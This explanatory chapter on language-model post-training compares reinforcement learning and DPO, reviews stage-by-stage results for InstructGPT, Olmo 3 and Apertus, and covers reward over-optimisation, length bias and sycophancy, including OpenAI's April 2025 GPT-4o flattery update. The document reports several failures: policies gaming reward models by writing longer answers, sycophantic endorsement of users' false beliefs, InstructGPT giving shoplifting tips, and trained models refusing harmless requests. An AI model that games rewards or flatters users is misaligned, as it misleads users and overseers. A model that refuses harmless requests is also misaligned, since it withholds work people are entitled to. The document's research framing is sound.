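Developers who document their models now often use both approaches. Olmo 3 (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with a GRPO-style algorithm. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) includes reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. DeepSeek R1 used GRPO. *R-Align* (2026) still trained policies by reinforcement learning, but with reward models that write out their judgements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their leading models' training methods in this detail, so outsiders can't tell how common PPO is among them.

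### Why reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and can push down the bad ones, which supervised training can't do. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" 90% of the time, "Lyon" 8% of the time, and something neutral the other 2%. If the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, the average reward is 0.82. Subtracting this average gives "Paris" an advantage of 0.18 and "Lyon" one of −1.82. Training therefore pushes "Lyon" down, each time it is sampled, about ten times as strongly as it pushes "Paris" up.

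DPO can also lower the probability of bad answers, and its pairs can come from the model itself, so this alone doesn't explain why developers should train a separate reward model. The extra step looks pointless in one respect, because all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the rankings. Its scores for new answers contain no new human judgement, so passing the rankings through it can lose information but can't add any.

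Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalized this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They proved that RLHF and direct training on the pairs arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training is perfect. This holds regardless of how much data there is or what it covers.

Their experiments contradicted the theorem. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. To keep the comparison fair, they used DPO for both the offline and online versions, with the same starting model, settings and number of updates. They trained the offline version on the human pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the highest-scoring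 and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair to train on. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across datasets of different sizes. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO also helped, with no further human labels.

#### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues found evidence against three obvious explanations for why the online policy did better than the offline one. It also did better on the mathematical objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, so its advantage wasn't only from learning to produce what GPT-4o prefers. Both versions used the same form of KL penalty, which counts against the idea that the penalty works better online. Nearly tripling the online training set barely improved the win rate, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from extra samples making a good policy easier to find.

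Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the researchers collected a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o labelled them. Online training still improved the DPO policy.

One difference did hold up, and the researchers wanted to explain it. A separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than a policy used as a reward model through the DPO formula, even though both had started from the same network and learned from the same pairs.

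#### Judging may be easier than writing

They answer that a rule for judging outputs is often simpler than a policy for producing good ones. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires a policy that gives the right direction at every junction. A network can learn the simple rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then turns the rule into directions. On this view, reinforcement learning narrows the search to policies that would be best under some simple reward, without adding information.

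DPO still has to solve the harder task, because its implied reward is a sum over tokens. To get the next token's probability right, the policy has to account for everything that could follow. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

Swamy and colleagues found some support for this in summarisation, where a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size. They then ran two tests of the prediction that online training loses its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and online training gained about one point at most. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the new one in the same order, and online training gained nothing. With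 this measure, a perfect judge would need the reference summary for each post, and a model that had it could write it out.

These are good tests because their results could have counted against the hypothesis. But they are only two experiments on one task with small models, and the researchers claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it.

#### A competing explanation

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute a version of this argument. They agree that a policy used as a judge is often less accurate than a separate reward model, but deny that this is because the policy also has to learn to write good answers.

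Such a policy can provably rank every correct answer above every wrong one while almost never writing a correct one. To give correct answers a lead of 1 in implied reward with β at 0.5, the policy needs to multiply their total probability by at most exp(2), or about 7.4. If that probability started at one in a billion, it can stay below one in a hundred million.

The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the DPO formula distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but it produced no correct routes.

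Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to exact wording. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Sure" less likely. A separate reward model scores an internal summary of the answer, in which the two words may look nearly the same. The researchers trained separate reward models and policies to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The reward models were right every time, while the policies were right only about 2% of the time, which means they nearly always preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

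The difference was smaller on ordinary chat data, with six models of up to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models usually did better than the policies when another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, but the policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The proof refutes the claim that a model must be able to write correct answers before it can recognise them. It is a weaker reply to Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about how many comparisons it takes to learn a reward model or a policy. Razin and colleagues also didn't compare online training with offline training. But their explanation, sensitivity to wording, may fit Swamy and colleagues' two tests just as well. A two-word summary leaves little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L scores exact word matches, so sensitivity to wording should do little harm in either test. An experiment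 with long answers, many possible wordings and a reward that is as hard to learn as the policy would help separate the two explanations.

A model may not be a good enough judge to improve itself, even if judging is easier than writing in general. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to evaluate its own answers. Using the trained judge as the reward model improved the policy no more than using the same model prompted to judge without that training. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the writer.

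## What each training stage adds to a dialogue model

Ouyang and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-3 to measure what each stage of InstructGPT's training added. The first was GPT-3 with no further training. The second was the same model with a prompt containing a few worked examples of how to respond to instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose between their prompts. The third version was the SFT model, and the fourth added reinforcement learning with PPO. The fifth, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, also mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage. Each version came in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

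### What labellers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Labellers compared each version's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, a convenient baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range.

Labellers ranked GPT-3 lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, the SFT model and then the two PPO versions, which they liked about equally. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In direct comparisons at the largest size, InstructGPT won 85% of the time against GPT-3 and 71% against prompted GPT-3. Those win rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale used for reward models, so an hour's work on a prompt closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

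Some of PPO's advantage over SFT may come from extra human data rather than from reinforcement learning. The PPO models also benefited from the labellers' rankings, and OpenAI didn't train a model on the extra demonstrations that the same labelling effort could have produced.

However, more supervised data would not have been enough if it was the wrong kind. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the same SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues note that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming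 made up about 57%.

### Prompts, judges and correctness

Most of the test prompts came from customers using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

The judges could also have favoured models trained on their own choices. To check this, OpenAI hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the habits of the original 40 labellers. But the new labellers came from the same vendors and judged under the same instructions, so they could easily have missed the same problems as the first group.

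A bigger problem is that a preference doesn't establish that an answer is correct. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, so the win rates mostly cover requests that a non-specialist can judge. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 was asked what a list does in a short program and produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in two fluent sentences. Almost anyone would prefer the explanation, but Ouyang and colleagues note that it isn't quite right.

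### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as a customer's request for a summary of an article, supply all the information an answer needs. On these tasks, labellers found that 41% of GPT-3's answers contained information that was not in the source, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception, can be split by training stage. Human raters found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Automatic judges rated 25% of answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as both truthful and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model, 75% for the PPO version and 69% for the version also trained on pretraining text. Nearly all the gain on this test therefore came after the training on demonstrations. When the researchers told the SFT model to reply "I have no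 comment" unless it was certain, it avoided false answers mostly by saying less. Of its answers, 85% were judged true, but only 21% were both true and informative.

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations with an automatic tool. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared. With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, while InstructGPT gave tips.

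Training did not reduce bias. One test uses pairs of sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". A model with no preference gives both sentences the same probability and scores 1 bit of entropy. GPT-3 averaged 0.735, the SFT model 0.503 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.696, lower than GPT-3's 0.796. The measure is crude, because the score falls whenever a model favours one sentence more strongly, even if that sentence goes against the stereotype.

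### Losses on public benchmarks

The losses that led OpenAI to add pretraining text were large on some tests. These are the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with figures in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
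| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text to PPO reversed all of the loss on SQuAD and most of it on two other tests, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Without worked examples, it reversed much less of the loss. On DROP, for example, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO with pretraining text 15.2.

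Most of that last drop had already happened by the supervised stage, and worked examples removed it. This suggests that much of it was due to answer format. DROP's expected answers are a few words long, such as "25 to 44", and scoring compares words, so a model that has learned to reply in helpful sentences loses points even when its answer is correct. The fall in PPO's scores with worked examples is harder to explain by format.

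Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" because they give developers a reason to prefer the model without this further training. The added stages took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. Training the SFT model took 4.9 and InstructGPT's reinforcement stage took 60, or about 0.1% and 1.6% as much. These stages improved the model more for OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in size did.

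Later developers devote a larger share of training to the stages after pretraining. *Olmo 3* reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, including roughly 9 for those stages.

### Summaries as a narrower test

The effects of imitation and feedback are easier to separate on a single task. Stiennon and colleagues compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. People usually preferred the small feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters', but they did not usually prefer the much larger supervised model's.

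The researchers also optimised summaries for the word-overlap measure ROUGE, and people preferred the ones optimised for the reward model. The choice of what to reward therefore mattered, not just the extra optimisation. The posters' own summaries were still fairly easy to beat, since the posters may not have been trying very hard.

The skill also carried over to news. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries received higher length-adjusted ratings than the human-written references, although all its human feedback had been about Reddit posts.

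### Olmo 3, benchmark by benchmark

OpenAI got its results when people supplied nearly all the training signal. In Olmo 3's training, other models and automatic checks largely replaced people. In the final reinforcement learning stage, programs checked the answers to about 71% of the Instruct model's prompts, and a language model scored the rest.

The developers published scores after each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, they were:

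| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
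| PopQA (short factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training produced the biggest gain in chat, as InstructGPT suggests it would, but it also added 12 points on MATH and 20 on logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the AIME score but reversed about a third of the chat gain, a drop of 10 points. Repeated runs of the same model typically vary by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, so the drop in chat is real, while the small changes on IFEval could be mostly noise.

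More reinforcement learning increased both the gains and the losses in this trade-off. When the developers extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

#### The supervised stage is the hardest to measure

The table starts after SFT, so it can't show what SFT added. *Olmo 3*'s experiments with different data mixes give some indication. Adding instruction-following examples to a small mix raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1. Adding mathematics examples instead raised the score on school-level word problems from 30.1 to 39.7, but lowered IFEval to 54.0. During SFT, the model mostly learned what the examples contained, and sometimes got worse at other tasks.

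*EngGPT2* (2026), which documents another open model, reports scores from before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT left the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, almost unchanged at 50.7 and raised its 2026 AIME score from 47 to 53. The preference stage that followed raised the MMLU-Pro score to 57.3 and the AIME score to 70.

Figures like these probably understate how much demonstrations contribute. Olmo 3's developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining, so their base model had already been trained on some of the kinds of material that GPT-3 was first given in fine-tuning.

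#### Separating one stage from the next

A stage's gain also depends on what came before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point about single training sequences, and compares five different sequences to get round it. Olmo 3's developers ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, adding DPO and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning separately and together. These are average scores on ten benchmarks:

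| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT only** | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| **SFT and DPO** | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so the gains from the two stages mostly did not overlap. On IFEval, the entire gain came from reinforcement learning, and DPO alone slightly lowered the score. On AIME 2024, nearly all of the gain came from DPO. On AIME 2025, either stage alone added about 5 points, but both together added only 6.6, which suggests that the model learned some of the same things from each. Each result comes from one evaluation run, so the smaller differences could easily change if the evaluation were repeated.

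DPO also seems to have extended what the model could solve. The DPO version solved more AIME problems than the SFT version, even with up to 32 attempts at each problem. If DPO had only made the model more consistent, that many attempts should have let the SFT version catch up.

### The same stages in another order

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report results after each training stage for a fully open Swiss model family trained with reinforcement learning before preference training. The reinforcement learning stage used only rewards from checkable tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised IFEval from 83.5 to 90.8 and MATH from 38.0 to 45.8, but AlpacaEval only from 22.6 to 25.9. Preference training with DPO then raised AlpacaEval to 59.4 and MATH to 52.8, while IFEval fell slightly to 89.8.

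In both families, the large gain in judged chat quality came from preference training, whichever stage came first. Some of Apertus's gain may reflect longer answers. Reinforcement learning had cut the model's average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and a round of DPO on fixed pairs then raised it to 495. The preference stages also made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

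Xu and colleagues never used six of their benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average by 5.9 points on the 37 benchmarks they did use, but by only 0.7 on the other six. Reinforcement learning added 3.1 points on the 37 and 2.5 on the six, so much more of its gain carried over. The comparison is imperfect because the six include no tests of chat, safety or tool use, where DPO helped most. Still, the result is a good reason to discount the average gains that developers report on benchmarks they tuned against.

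The smaller Apertus model had a further stage that trained it to follow a published charter of values. Its score for agreement with the charter barely changed during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, from 33.4 after SFT to 34.3, then rose to 56.8 after DPO and 66.7 at the end.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, also puts human-feedback training last, to improve open-ended answers that no program can check. Olmo 3's developers chose the opposite order because reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model. The difference partly reflects different goals, since no later training changes the writing style that the last stage produces.

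### Factual accuracy

Effects on factual accuracy are less consistent. In all four Olmo 3 models with published stages, PopQA scores rose after DPO and then fell after reinforcement learning. When Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on longer factual answers, DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. These results can both be right, because a model that asserts less can make fewer errors while answering fewer obscure questions.

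The same researchers trained the Olmo 3 base model on their own small set of demonstrations, rewritten to match the model's existing knowledge. Better demonstrations improved the accuracy of the model's claims as much as two extra training stages did. With supervised training alone, a higher share of its claims were supported than for any of the three official versions, and it made about as many supported claims in total.

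*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. It uses 22,267 questions to follow two older open model families, Zephyr and Tülu 3, from the base model through each later stage. It reports that supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks each made confident errors worse.

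## How optimising for approval goes wrong in dialogue

During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Tracking this with human judges would be very expensive, because detecting small changes in quality takes many comparisons at many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a model instead of human judges.

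### A reward model standing in for people

They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold model, which was not used directly in the optimisation.

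They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among more answers counts as moving further. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

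α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it (this β isn't the KL coefficient). If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) = 2. This peak corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers and has a gold score of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the score falls to 0.75, and at d = 4 it is zero.

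The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, with a gold score of about 1.8. The fitted coefficients differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy to get the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the methods, but it works well within a single method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

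Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of every gain in score would be real, and quality would keep rising. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but this stops being true beyond some length that the data doesn't cover.

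Optimising a faulty reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, so that every score is wrong but the ranking is correct. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

#### Larger reward models and more data

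Larger reward models over-optimised less. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, which four passes over the same comparisons did not. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance.

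Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much quality improves with more comparison data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by only about 41%. The useful KL divergence rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the distance a policy can usefully move grows just as slowly as the quality. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing in real reinforcement learning.

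DPO has this problem too, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO-type methods follow the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh rankings

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

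A stronger penalty can also sacrifice real improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up but flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With one reward model, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy performed considerably worse than it could have. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward. With this change, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss in performance. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels.

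Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on summaries like those in their training data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles therefore helped, especially when the members had been pretrained separately, which takes a lot of compute. They didn't remove faults that all the members shared. Assistants still overused formulaic layouts, and summaries still became too long when rewarded for quality and too short when rewarded for factual accuracy.

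Averaging reward models cancels their independent errors but not the errors they share. If five models misjudge an answer by 0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2, the errors average to zero. If every model also adds 0.5 because the answer is long, the average is 0.5 too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that maximises its members' average reward, including their shared bias. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, whereas human raters' tastes systematically affect the data that every member learns from.

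Fresh rankings address a different weakness, which is that the reward model hasn't been trained on the policy's new answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models. In each round, a gold model labelled comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The best version trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model every time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

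Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula had suggested diminishing returns. Under it, splitting the same distance into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four.

### Longer answers

Length is the easiest learned fault to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human comparisons of long answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared SFT and PPO answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so almost all of it had come from writing more. The remaining share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the SFT answers were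 already near the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen, longer length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer text on both datasets and won only 48% and 52%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also erased most of the gain. Training for length while staying close to the SFT model seems to have made the answers more descriptive, which a judge could reasonably like.

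Both the data and the optimisation contribute to the bias towards longer answers. In all three datasets, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model amplified this slight preference into a correlation of 0.72 between length and score, and PPO then more than doubled the length of answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding artificial comparisons worked better, reducing the correlation to 0.35 and raising accuracy slightly, to 62.5%.

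They also tried changing the reinforcement stage. These are the WebGPT results:

| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 42% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50% |
| KL coefficient three times as large | 120 | 45% |
| Long answers left out of the updates | 127 | 48% |
| Rewards rescaled by their running mean and spread | 128 | 49% |

The last two methods removed most of the extra length with no statistically clear loss in win rate. No method worked everywhere. A direct length penalty shortened dialogue answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, and training failed on the other two datasets. For DPO-type methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction doesn't relieve over-optimisation and may make it worse. If a policy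 can't gain by writing more, it may well exploit another weakness.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The bias comes from raters' preference for agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies when optimisation makes sycophancy worse.

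Suppose a user states a false belief and the SFT model endorses it 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, the optimal-policy formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β), where β is the KL coefficient. Agreement rises to 54% when β is 0.5 and to 98% when β is 0.1. If the SFT model had agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 0.5 would raise this to just 2.7%. Good knowledge before the reinforcement stage therefore protects against this effect, at least when the KL penalty is fairly strong.

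Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a reward that favours it on average, because the average reward gap depends on the log-odds of their choices. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but reject it 99% of the time in a tenth pair where agreeing is dangerous. The nine pairs contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can reverse this outcome, because the result depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

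Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a wrong answer suggested with some hesitation. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and the reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure.

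They then split the prompts by which side the reward favoured and applied best-of-N sampling. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. Since the reward favoured correction on most of these prompts, stronger optimisation would push towards the truth on most of them. That makes it harder to interpret why a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart.

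This 2026 measurement covers only public reward models. The reward signals behind the leading commercial chatbots are private, so users can't infer from the measurement how often those chatbots will flatter them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising above the SFT model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5, the size of the agreeing answers' advantage. They didn't test the penalty in training, although they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. Detecting false agreement is the difficult part. The detector has to identify when the user is wrong, or the penalty will also discourage the model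 from agreeing with people who are right. A policy can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as in Anthropic's live conversations, but they haven't tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

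On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

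A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.5 above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so reinforcement learning now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, or a test with the user ratings removed, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

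OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because a flattered user is quite likely to press thumbs-up, it was poorly suited to catching sycophancy that those same ratings may have caused.

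Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the positive metrics more weight than those impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities.

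In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, introduce an optional early testing phase for some releases, and announce even subtle updates. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI catches a bad model. The account gives no measurement of how much less sycophantic later models became.

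### Less varied answers

Optimisation can make answers more alike even when raters have almost no preference. Suppose an SFT model, asked to name a colour of the rainbow, gives each of the seven equally often, and the reward model scores "red" 0.1 above the others. The optimal policy outputs "red" 96% of the time with InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, but only 17% of the time with a coefficient of 0.5, close to the original 14%. The stronger penalty preserves variety, but it also limits how far training can improve a bad answer.

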